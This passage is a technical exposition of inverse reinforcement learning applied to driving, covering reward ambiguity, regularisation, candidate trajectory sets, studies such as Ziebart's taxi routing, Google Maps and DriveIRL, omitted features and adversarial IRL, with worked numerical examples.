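Unlimited recordings would determine π but not V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that V can be any function, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. They also point out that n states and k actions give nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns free, one value of V per state.

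In the table below, a car is either behind the trucks or in the left lane, every action succeeds, and γ is 0.9. The driver takes the better action 90% of the time.

| Situation and action | Probability | Reward if V is 0 in both | Reward if V is 0 behind the trucks and 5 in the left lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the trucks: pull out | 0.9 | −0.11 | −4.61 |
| Behind the trucks: stay | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
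| Left lane: stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Left lane: drop back | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.70 |

The first reward describes a driver who likes pulling out, and the second describes one who dislikes it but does it to be in the left lane afterwards. The two drivers behave identically on this road because the added terms are a form of potential-based shaping. But those terms use this road's transition probabilities, so they no longer cancel when the probabilities change. If only one attempt in five succeeds and a failed attempt leaves the car behind the trucks, the first driver still pulls out 90% of the time and the second about 65%.

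A linear reward with few features removes most of this freedom, because V(s) − γE[V(s′)] must also be a weighted sum of those features. In that case, the choice of features resolves the ambiguity, rather than maximum entropy. Observing the same driver under different conditions can also restrict V.

The assumed noise level sets the scale of the costs. If the drivers behind the truck were twice as noisy as assumed, costs of 0.704 and 1.430 would explain their choices just as well.

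### Regularisation is another preference

In practice, engineers subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood, a technique called regularisation. If the one abrupt driver had overtaken gently instead, the counts would be 3, 7 and 0. Without the penalty, both costs would then grow without limit, because matching these counts requires giving the abrupt manoeuvre a probability of exactly zero. Subtracting 0.01 × (θ₁² + θ₂²) from the average log-likelihood stops them at about 0.58 and 1.5. If the factor is 0.1 instead, they stop at about 0.36 and 0.84.

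The penalty can have a statistical basis. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that if the engineer knows each feature average only to within some margin, the right correction is to penalize the absolute size of each weight in proportion to that margin. This helps keep the weights from overfitting to a sample of ten drivers.

The penalty also chooses between weights that the data cannot distinguish. With two identical copies of the shortfall feature, a very small squared penalty gives each a cost weight of 0.176. If the second copy uses units half as large, which doubles its values, the same penalty gives weights of 0.070 to the first copy and 0.141 to the second. An absolute-value penalty is the same for every non-negative split when the copies are identical, but it puts all the weight on the second once the units differ. The drivers' behavior is the same throughout, so the split reflects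 a convention about units rather than their preferences.

The entropy rule is a similar preference. The 2026 paper on mean-field games calls the result "the least biased explanation of the data", but that description is fair only relative to the features and possible actions the modeler specified.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for route choice. They recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh by GPS for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They fitted the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, circular or noisy, trained on 20% of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

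Each route had 22 features: its miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The program was given each trip's start and end and had to predict the route. To save time, it compared only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
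| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under turn-by-turn costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model improves greatly on the fastest route. It improves on the best other model that learned costs by only about one percentage point of distance, though Ziebart and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant. The gain in probability is clearer, since the maximum entropy model gave the actual routes nearly three times as much probability, on a geometric average, as the turn-by-turn model.

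In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the trips and added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate feature for every road segment. The predicted routes matched 82.6% of the distance driven, and in 61.0% of trips they matched at least 90% of the route. At intersections, the model predicted 93.2% of turns correctly, compared with 86.2% for the best model based on recently driven segments. Its advantage was smaller when predicting an unknown destination. After 10% of a trip, its average error was 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for the best competing model, but after 60% the competing model was slightly more accurate.

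The taxi weights also have the same ambiguity as the weights of the duplicated feature. Each road segment has one road type, one speed category and one lane category, so the mileages within each of the three sets add up to the length of the route (5.6 miles in an example from the companion paper). Adding 20 seconds per mile to the cost of every road type and subtracting 20 from every speed category therefore leaves the cost of every route unchanged. If local streets cost 90 seconds per mile and interstates 30, the change makes them 110 and 50, so local streets go from 3 times as costly as interstates to 2.2 times. The predictions stay the same, but the learned cost of each road type, which both papers plot in seconds, depends partly on the penalty or on how the algorithm searches.

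### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. It used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, all from people using navigation. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of which were adjustable rewards, one for each stretch of road. Training took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over many processors.

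The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward raised the share of routes that exactly matched the traveller's by a relative 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, so about half of the model's routes still differed from the traveller's by at least one segment.

The choice of IRL algorithm contributed little of this. The best method, receding horizon inverse planning, treats the traveller's first ten steps as noisy, as maximum entropy does, and assumes the traveller takes the best route after that. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers, though it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The reward model mattered much more. In nine test cities, maximum entropy matched 45.2% of car routes with a linear reward and 50.1%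 with a reward that combined a neural network with the separate parameters for each road.

Those parameters don't all describe what travellers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was always open. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the error. This helps navigation, but anyone reading the weights would mistake the correction for a preference. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences. In a footnote, they also cite maximum entropy as a way to "induce a unique solution" when several rewards fit, which blurs the difference between a unique distribution and a unique reward.

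Both applications model which roads drivers take, not how they control their vehicles. The road networks are deterministic, so a driver who chooses to turn left ends up on the road to the left, whatever other cars do. Each junction offers only a few actions, so the backward pass can sum over them exactly. In vehicle control, acceleration and steering vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral that usually has to be approximated. The outcome of a merge also depends on what another driver decides to do.

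## Learning driving rewards from recorded traffic

Researchers who work with recorded traffic approximate the integral over all possible trajectories with a list of one to a few thousand candidates. The list is meant to save computation, but it also affects the fitted weights and can change their signs.

### From tracks to features

Most of these studies follow the same steps:

1. Extract each vehicle's track from the recording.
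2. Convert the track into feature totals and scale them.
3. Generate candidate trajectories that start from the same situation, and calculate their features.
4. Score the candidates with the current weights and turn the scores into probabilities.
5. Compare the average features under these probabilities with the driver's features.
6. Adjust the weights and return to step 4 until the difference is small.
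7. In the car, generate new candidates and follow the one with the highest score.

Steps 4 to 6 are the gradient method of maximum entropy IRL, with the candidates standing in for all possible trajectories.

The first step, choosing which trajectories to learn from, involves judgement. In *Research on Anthropomorphic Obstacle Avoidance Trajectory Planning for Adaptive Driving Scenarios*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2024) used highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic, to find examples of drivers steering round a slower vehicle. They excluded lane changes with nothing ahead, slip-road merges, speeds below 30 km/h and cases where a surrounding vehicle was out of view. In 97% of the remaining 262 trajectories, forward speed changed by less than 10%, so the researchers treated it as constant. This is a fair approximation, but a reward fitted this way can't capture how the driver weighs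 braking against steering, because none of the candidate trajectories includes braking.

Tracks also contain measurement errors, and calculating jerk magnifies them. At ten positions per second, an estimate of jerk from four successive positions is (x₃ − 3x₂ + 3x₁ − x₀) / 0.001. An error of one centimetre in x₁ therefore adds a false jerk of 30 m/s³, several times what a passenger would normally feel. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) smoothed their tracks and then replaced each one with a polynomial curve that had the same start and end conditions. Their candidates were also polynomial curves, so without this step the human trajectory would have looked jerkier than every alternative. But the replacement also means that the jerk weight describes the fitted curve more than how the driver used the pedals.

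Typical features for a trajectory of N time steps are:

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Speed deviation | (1/N) Σ (vₜ − v_desired)² |
| Acceleration | (1/N) Σ aₜ² |
| Jerk | (1/N) Σ ((aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt)² |
| Short headway | Σ exp(−(gapₜ/vₜ)²) |
| Lane offset | (1/N) Σ dₜ², where dₜ is the distance from the lane centre |

Huang and colleagues' headway formula turns the time gap to the car in front into a number between 0 and 1. At 25 m/s, a gap of 50 metres gives 0.02, 30 metres gives 0.24 and 15 metres gives 0.70. The exponent applied to acceleration also matters. Squaring acceleration makes one second at 4 m/s² count as much as 16 seconds at 1 m/s², while taking the absolute value, as Huang and colleagues do, makes it count as much as only four seconds.

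These features have different units, so researchers usually scale them, often by dividing each one by its largest value in the dataset. The weights then depend on that value. If a single bad recording doubles the largest jerk, every scaled jerk value halves, and the weight on jerk has to double to express the same preference.

### Three ways to choose the alternatives

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, learned the styles of individual drivers from motorway demonstrations. They used a single alternative, the best trajectory under the current weights. An optimiser finds that trajectory, and its features stand in for the average over all trajectories. The log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

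log P ≈ w·f(demonstration) − w·f(best).

This works if drivers are close to optimal. However, if the optimiser finds the best trajectory, the expression is at most zero, and setting all weights to zero reaches that maximum. For the ten drivers behind the truck, zero weights are the only maximum, so the approximation brings back the problem that the probabilistic model solved. It also loses the scale of the weights, which in the full model reflects how noisy the driver is.

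Wu, Yan and colleagues still used this approximation in 2024. They fitted separate weights to each demonstrated manoeuvre, then fitted a formula that predicts the weights from the car's speed and its speed relative to the vehicle ahead. This lets the planner treat an urgent swerve differently from a relaxed one. But a single manoeuvre is consistent with a very wide range of weights, so some of the variation the formula describes may come from this ambiguity rather than from changes in what drivers want.

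Sampling many feasible trajectories avoids the assumption that drivers are optimal. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) generated collision-free paths, smoothed them so that a car could follow them, and combined them with different speed profiles. They sampled profiles for both yielding and going first where two cars were about to meet. The data came from American roundabouts and included 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another. They compared their method with Kuderer's, with an approximation based only on small changes to the demonstration, and with a neural network that learned its own features.

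| Method | Mean distance from driver, free driving | Mean distance, merging | Training time, free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 6 min |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 1,800 min |
| Small changes to the demonstration | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 60 min |
| Neural network | 3.73 m | 1.53 m | 40 min |

The time saving is the clearest result. The sampler runs once, before training, while the best-trajectory method must solve a new optimisation problem for every demonstration after each change to the weights. The gains in distance are smaller, and the free-driving test has only 33 trajectories. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small for the neural network, so its poor result is weak evidence about neural networks in general. They also report that their method gave the human trajectories a higher likelihood than any competitor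 did, but they calculated this likelihood against their own sampler's trajectories, which favours the method trained on them.

Wu and colleagues' interpretation of the weights is less convincing. For free driving, the weights are 1 for forward acceleration, 0.363 for jerk, 0.14 for speed and 0.001 for lateral acceleration. For merging, the jerk weight is only 0.007, and they conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. But the two sets of weights come from different roundabouts, and jerk tends to rise and fall with acceleration, so lowering one weight and raising the other can have little effect on the fit. On a fixed path, speed determines lateral acceleration, which may explain why the weight for lateral acceleration is nearly zero. And since every sampled trajectory is free of collisions, we can't infer from the data how much the drivers wanted to avoid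 a collision.

A third source of alternatives is the car's own planner. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used a Volkswagen prototype whose planner searches through combinations of acceleration and steering and keeps about 4,000 candidates per planning cycle. They treated the candidate closest to what the human did as the demonstration, which guarantees that the car can carry it out. The reward had 12 features: seven for the car's motion, such as speed, acceleration and jerk, and others for the road, such as distance to the lane centre and the kerb.

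Rosbach and colleagues compared the learned weights with random ones and with those of a motion-planning expert. Training from random weights reduced the average distance between the planner's choice and the human drive by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curvy ones. Training from the expert's weights reduced it by 22% and 4%, respectively. They conclude that learning outperforms manual tuning. However, the comparison somewhat favours learning, because the expert had tuned one set of weights for general driving, while the algorithm learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads.

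The test was also easier than driving in real traffic. Rosbach and colleagues recorded static scenes with object recognition switched off, and moved the car back to the human's position after every planning cycle, so errors couldn't build up. The fitting is also somewhat circular, because the planner discards options that score badly under its current reward, so the current weights help choose the alternatives used to fit the next ones.

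### How the candidates change the weights

The fitted penalties depend heavily on the list of candidates. Of the ten drivers, three stayed behind the truck, six overtook gently and one overtook abruptly. With one candidate per manoeuvre, the penalties were 0.352 for speed shortfall and 0.715 for jerk.

Suppose that a sampler instead produces three nearly identical gentle overtakes and one candidate for each of the other manoeuvres. The 60% of drivers who overtook gently are now spread over three candidates with 20% each. A gentle candidate is therefore only two thirds as likely as staying and twice as likely as the abrupt overtake:

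4θ₁ − θ₂ = log(2/3) and 3θ₂ − θ₁ = log 2.

The solution is θ₁ ≈ −0.048 and θ₂ ≈ 0.215. The cost of losing speed has become negative, as if the drivers preferred to lose speed.

Leaving out a candidate causes a different problem. If the sampler never produces an abrupt overtake, the program matches the one abrupt driver to the nearest candidate, a gentle overtake. The counts become 3 and 7, which leaves only one equation for two unknowns, 4θ₁ − θ₂ = log(7/3) = 0.847. It is satisfied by θ₁ = 0.212 and θ₂ = 0, but also by θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1.153.

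| Candidates | Shortfall cost | Jerk cost | Manoeuvre with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.352 | 0.715 | Overtake gently |
| Three gentle, one each of the others | −0.048 | 0.215 | Stay behind the truck |
| No abrupt overtake | Undetermined | Undetermined | Overtake gently |

With the costs in the second row, the model still predicts that 60% of drivers overtake gently. But a planner picks the single candidate with the highest reward, so this car would stay behind the truck even though most of the drivers overtook.

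Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. In the example, this would leave one gentle overtake and restore the original costs. In their free-driving test, resampling cut the mean distance from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In the merging test, it raised the likelihood of the human trajectories but also slightly increased the mean distance, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. There is also no neutral way to choose which features define the bins or how wide the bins are.

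### Personal rewards on a busy motorway

Huang and colleagues asked whether each driver needs a separate reward. They used recordings of US Highway 101 in California from 7:50 to 8:05 a.m., taken from the public traffic dataset NGSIM. Their candidate trajectories combined staying in lane or changing to either side with a range of target speeds. The reward included features for speed, comfort, headway and courtesy, with courtesy measured as the total speed that other vehicles lose because of the driver's manoeuvre.

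The error was the distance between the human driver's position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most likely trajectories. Over 100 vehicles, it averaged 1.745 metres with a personal reward for each driver and 2.306 metres with one shared reward. A standard pair of traffic formulas, the intelligent driver model (IDM) for following and MOBIL for lane changes, had an error of 3.596 metres. Part of the gap between the formulas and the learned models comes from the measure, because the formulas produce a single trajectory and the learned models are scored on the closest of three.

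The advantage of personal rewards may also be partly an artefact of how they were tested. Each vehicle was filmed for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut this footage into 50 five-second segments, which must overlap heavily. They then tested each personal reward on scenes from the same minute. The fitted weights could therefore reflect either the driver's preferences or the traffic around the car at the time. A second recording of the same driver on another day would help separate the two.

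Huang and colleagues tested how other cars should behave while the program evaluates candidate trajectories. Normally, a following car slowed down if the candidate left it too little room. When all other cars kept to their recorded tracks instead, the error of the personal rewards fell from 1.494 to 1.433 metres on the training data but rose from 1.816 to 1.876 metres on the test data. The researchers suggest that with fixed tracks, many lane changes end in a simulated crash or look too risky. The program then discounts options that the driver really had, because other people would have made room. The differences are only about six centimetres, but the shared reward showed the same pattern. Removing the courtesy feature raised the test error of the personal rewards slightly more, to 1.899 metres.

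### Predicting how others respond to each plan

A braking rule for following cars captures only a small part of how people react. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a neural network that predicts the movements of up to ten nearby road users separately for each plan. At a junction, for example, the network might predict that another car will go first if the plan is to yield, but wait if the plan is to go. A linear reward with seven features then scores each plan together with its predicted consequences.

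Each recording contains only the plan that the car followed, so the training data can't show directly what would have happened under another plan. The network has to generalise from scenes where cars yielded and scenes where they didn't. Its predictions were about 10% better than those of a version that ignored the plan. For unusual plans, however, it sometimes predicts that other road users will carry on regardless and collide with the car. Huang and colleagues note that the planner will reject such plans, which is safe but could rule out a manoeuvre that people would have accommodated.

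They trained the reward on 10,564 examples from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of urban driving recordings, and tested it on 2,246. The error is again the distance at five seconds for the best of three attempts if the method allows three.

| Method | Error | Correct lane choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward learned by IRL | 2.78 m | 90.12% |
| Neural network that scores the plans | 2.91 m | 89.91% |
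| Neural network that outputs speed and lane | 5.66 m | 85.56% |
| IDM and MOBIL | 7.59 m | 75.63% |

The linear reward did about as well as a neural network that scored the same plans, and people can interpret its seven weights. It also came closer to human driving than hand-tuned weights did. A max-margin method did nearly as well as maximum entropy, so here too the choice of IRL algorithm made little difference.

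Better predictions alone wouldn't remove the remaining error. When Huang and colleagues gave the planner the true future movements of all other road users, it did only about as well as with the network's predictions. They attribute the error to the small set of 10 to 30 candidates and the linear reward. The demonstrations came only from the vehicle labelled as the self-driving car in each scene, because it never drove aggressively or unsafely. The weights therefore describe a careful fleet vehicle rather than an average motorist. The test was also open-loop, so the planner's choices never affected what the car met next.

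### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional, as the first to use IRL to drive a car in dense urban traffic. They trained it on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, split into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow other traffic.

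DriveIRL has three parts. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 trajectories that follow the route, with accelerations ranging from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to a moderate 1.5 m/s². A hand-written safety filter removes the dangerous ones. A neural network trained with the maximum entropy method scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

The filter asks what would happen if the car followed a trajectory for one second and then braked firmly at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles braked at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. Consider two cars travelling at 15 m/s, about 54 km/h. The car in front stops within 32 metres. The car behind travels 15 metres in the first second and 45 metres while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 60 − 32 + 1.5 = 29.5 metres, or about two seconds, to be allowed to hold its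 speed. (The filter also limits how suddenly the car brakes, which makes the required gap slightly longer.)

A formula, not the learned reward, sets the minimum safe distance. Within that limit, the scorer determines whether to leave extra room, how early to brake and how briskly to pull away, but not which route or lane to take. The filter also affected the scorer's training, because Phan-Minh and colleagues removed possibly unsafe trajectories before matching the human's drive to the nearest candidate. Without this step, the collision score rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

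The reward uses familiar inputs, including time to collision, distance to the vehicle ahead, jerk and the speed limit. Unlike the weighted sums described so far, it passes them through networks with about 88,700 parameters, where they interact before the final sum. The weight on jerk therefore no longer shows how much a unit of jerk lowers the reward.

In simulation, Phan-Minh and colleagues let each planner drive for ten seconds while the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. They compared DriveIRL with IDM and with a car that follows its lane at constant speed.

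| Planner | Distance from human | Collision | Tailgating | Comfort (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 2.204 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 2.351 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.830 |
| IDM | 4.478 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 3.963 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.992 |

DriveIRL's driving is much closer to the human's than IDM's is, and somewhat safer, but less comfortable. The comfort scores may be too low because the simulation moves the car along its planned path without modelling its controls, which can create jolts that a real car wouldn't produce. The safety scores may also be too low, because a car behind DriveIRL only repeats its recorded motion and won't brake if DriveIRL drives more slowly than the human did.

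Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip. The safety operator took over in zones where this was required, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all takeovers were required. These drives show that a learned scorer can work in heavy traffic with a person ready to intervene, but fewer than 16 autonomous miles can't establish how safe it is.

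### Inferred rewards and newer scorers

The most direct successor is *TreeIRL* (2025), which combines IRL with tree search, a method that explores branching sequences of actions. Its simulated tests compare it with classical and recent planners in more than 7,000 scenarios, about 40 hours of driving in Las Vegas. The tests are still limited to lane following and keeping a distance, which the paper describes as difficult enough to challenge state-of-the-art planners. The other vehicles again replay their recordings, on the grounds that replayed behaviour is human by definition. Each replayed movement is human, but the vehicles do not react to a car in front as a human driver would.

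Imitation has not made hand-written scoring obsolete, at least on nuPlan, a public benchmark that grew out of the same Las Vegas driving programme and scores closed-loop driving out of 100. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reproduces nuPlan results for two planners. PDM-Closed, which relies on hand-written rules, scores 92.84 with replayed traffic and 92.13 when the other vehicles react. Plan-R1, a neural planner, scores 85.48 and 81.01 in the same two settings when trained by imitation alone, and 88.89 and 87.71 after further training by reinforcement learning. Neither planner infers a reward from human driving, so the comparison doesn't cover IRL.

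Many recent planners also learn a scoring function, but from a different kind of data than IRL uses. The scorer in *CLOVER* (2026) learns to predict the component scores that an evaluation program would give a trajectory, such as those for map constraints and interactions with others. It is meant to reproduce a known set of rules quickly, whereas IRL is meant to infer what a driver wanted. This avoids reward ambiguity because the evaluator provides the target scores, but the evaluator's rules may not reflect good driving.

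*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats a learned scorer as a reward function and searches for new trajectories that score higher, instead of only ranking a fixed list. This can find better driving than any candidate on the list, but it can also find trajectories that the scorer overrates. Because of this risk, *CLOVER* trains its planner towards selected good candidates instead of the highest predicted score. IRL carries the same risk, since a reward fitted to a few dozen sensible candidates has not been trained to rank strange ones.

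### Human-like driving, good driving and the right reward

These studies mostly report either closeness to human trajectories or closed-loop driving quality. Closeness is usually measured as a distance in metres or as the likelihood of what the human did. Closed-loop quality covers collisions, progress and comfort when the car's own actions determine what happens next. A third measure is whether the learned reward is correct, meaning that it contains the driver's trade-offs and would still predict the driver's choices under different conditions.

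Even closeness has no standard definition. Wu and colleagues average the distance over the whole trajectory, while both studies by Huang and colleagues measure it at the end point of the best of three attempts. The 0.21 metres in one study therefore can't be compared with the 1.745 metres in another to judge which method is better.

A car can stay close to where the human drove and still drive badly. In the DriveIRL tests, the constant-speed car stayed closer to the human than IDM did (3.963 compared with 4.478), but its collision score was 32 times as high. This can happen because a car that brakes for a queue five seconds early may end up many metres from where the human was, while one that never brakes may be only a few metres off until it crashes. Removing DriveIRL's jerk feature had a similar but milder effect. It brought the car slightly closer to the human, from 2.290 to 2.201, but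 nearly doubled its tailgating score, from 0.015 to 0.029.

Good driving doesn't guarantee the right reward either. Suppose an engineer changed DriveIRL to add 100 points to the score of every trajectory that its safety filter rejects. The car would still match the human driver as closely and drive as well as before, because the filter removes those trajectories before they reach the scorer. But dangerous driving would now earn the highest reward, and switching off the filter would reveal the error at once. The same argument applies to rewards learned from candidate lists that exclude collisions, as in the roundabout and Highway 101 studies.

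Testing the reward itself requires either demonstrations generated from a known reward, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, or situations in which competing rewards predict different choices. Wu and colleagues came closest to the second kind of test when they applied weights learned at one set of roundabouts to merging roads with a different layout. The mean distance rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres in free driving, but only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres in merging. The merging result is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the weights, because rewards with different trade-offs could have predicted the same merges.

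## Missing features, mixed drivers and wrong assumptions about the driver

With plenty of data, a good set of candidate trajectories and a small penalty on large weights, maximum entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. Those weights can still be wrong if the features leave out something the driver cares about, if the demonstrations come from more than one kind of driver, or if the driver doesn't choose in the way the model describes. Collecting more recordings of the same kind doesn't fix any of these problems.

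### Where a missing feature goes

Suppose a driver on a slip road can merge or wait. Waiting scores 0. Merging scores 2, minus 1 if the gap is short and minus 2 if the driver behind the gap is erratic. The probability of merging is exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)), where s is the score for merging. An engineer records 200 such choices and measures the gaps, but has no feature for erratic driving. Erratic drivers tend to leave short gaps, so 80 of the 100 short gaps have an erratic driver behind them, compared with 20 of the 100 long gaps.

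| Gap | Neighbour | Cases | Score for merging | Driver merges | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Calm | 80 | 2 | 88% | 80% |
| Long | Erratic | 20 | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Short | Calm | 20 | 1 | 73% | 36% |
| Short | Erratic | 80 | −1 | 27% | 36% |

The fitted model has a base score of 1.42 for merging and a weight of −1.99 for a short gap. No other values fit as well, but the weight on short gaps is twice the driver's actual weight.

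Most of the error comes from the correlation between short gaps and erratic neighbours. The share of erratic neighbours is 0.6 higher at short gaps than at long ones, which would shift the gap weight by about 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, from −1 to −2.2. A smaller effect partly offsets this shift. Because the model leaves out the neighbour's behaviour, it can't explain why the driver accepts one short gap and refuses the next, so the choices look noisier than they are, and noise shrinks the weights towards zero. If half the neighbours were erratic whatever the gap, this effect alone would change the fitted weight from −1 to −0.80.

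The model's averages are right on this road. On a road where everyone drives calmly, the human driver would merge into 73% of short gaps, but a car that always takes the higher-scoring option would refuse them all. It would also accept every long gap beside an erratic driver, where the human hesitates. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that leaves out relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour.

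### Testing unpredictability as a feature

Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, tested whether real drivers respond to erratic drivers nearby. They used 917 seven-second lane changes for training and 163 for testing, taken from the NGSIM recordings of two Californian motorways, US-101 and I-80, and from the German highD dataset.

Their baseline reward has five features: distance from the target lane, deviation from the speed of nearby traffic, turning rate, and closeness in time to the vehicles ahead and to the vehicle behind in the target lane. The second reward adds two features that repeat the closeness measures but take unpredictability into account. To measure it, the researchers ran an existing program that forecasts how vehicles will move and recorded its average error z for each neighbour over the previous 0.2 seconds. The new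 features have the form

−exp( −(d² − cz²) / (t²v²) ),

where d is the distance to the neighbour, v is a speed, and c and t are constants that the researchers tuned. A badly predicted car therefore counts as closer than it is. If cz² is 144, a car 20 metres away counts as if it were 16 metres away.

The second reward produced trajectories closer to the human ones in all seven test sets. The gain ranged from 1% on one section of the I-80 data (from 4.43 to 4.38 metres) to 14% on one section of US-101 (from 6.12 to 5.27 metres), with a weighted average of 5.86%. In several test scenes, the car with the new features delayed its lane change beside an erratic vehicle, as the human did, while the baseline car cut in.

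This suggests, but doesn't establish, that unpredictability is the cause. Samavi and colleagues concede that any extra feature different enough from the baseline ones might improve the fit. Testing on new trajectories helps with this objection, but the US-101 section with the 14% gain had gained 31% in training, so some of the training improvement was overfitting. A stronger test would add a placebo, such as the same unpredictability values shuffled between vehicles. Erratic driving was also rare in the data. In one scene, the new features made the car too cautious. The forecast failed to predict that the vehicle ahead would speed up, and the car hung back even though the gap was growing.

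### Letting a program find the features

Since nobody can list everything drivers care about, researchers have tried to learn the features too. A method that Levine, Popović and Koltun published in 2010 builds features from logical combinations of simple measurements. It first assigns rewards to the states so that together they explain the demonstrations. It then fits a decision tree that predicts those rewards from yes-or-no tests, such as "short gap" and "erratic neighbour". Each branch of the tree becomes a new feature, and the two steps repeat. The resulting features can express a rule like "a short gap matters only beside an erratic driver", which separate weights for the two tests cannot. But ten such tests distinguish 1,024 situations, and a tree that splits them all has a separate reward for each.

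People can also teach a feature by comparing two scenes and saying, for instance, which one has the more erratic neighbour. A network learns to assign each scene a number φ, such that the probability of choosing scene A over scene B is exp(φ(A)) / (exp(φ(A)) + exp(φ(B))). This number can be used as an ordinary feature in a linear reward. The comparisons provide information that the driving doesn't, but only about a quantity someone thought to ask about.

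Automatic selection starts from a long list of candidate features and keeps those that improve the fit on held-out data. It handles correlated features badly when the list must be short. In the merging example, a program allowed only one feature would select the erratic neighbour, because that predicts the choices better than the gap does. The program would give this feature a weight of −2.52 instead of −2. With the gap left out, the car would treat a short gap as harmless whenever the neighbour was calm.

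A neural reward replaces the list of features with a network that takes in the measurements and outputs a score. Training still uses the difference between what the driver did and what the model predicts, but it now adjusts the network's parameters instead of a few weights.

### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, trains a neural reward without solving a full planning problem after every change. It alternates between two programs. A discriminator estimates the probability that a recorded step came from the expert instead of the learner, and the learner practises driving in ways that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator has a fixed form,

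D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / ( exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s) ),

where π is the learner's policy, which the program knows, and f is a neural network.

Suppose the expert and the learner reach the same situation equally often, and the expert pulls out 60% of the time but the learner only 20%. A step that pulls out then has a 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance of being the expert's, and the discriminator gives this answer when exp(f) is 0.6. The learner's reward for the step is

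log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π = log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10.

This reward is positive, so the learner pulls out more often. Once the learner also pulls out 60% of the time, D is one half and the reward is zero, but f stays at log 0.6. Generative adversarial imitation learning has no separate f, and its ideal discriminator ends up at one half everywhere, so it contains no information about what the expert wanted.

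What f records isn't yet the driver's reward. It approaches log π for the expert, which under the maximum entropy model is the reward plus a shaping term. If outcomes are certain and the reward depends only on the state,

f = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Adversarial IRL therefore splits f into two networks, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in the hope that h will absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. Setting the two expressions equal shows when that works:

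g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) ).

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If the sets of next states for different s overlap enough to connect all the states, V − h is a single constant C, and g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)C. The method then recovers the reward up to a constant.

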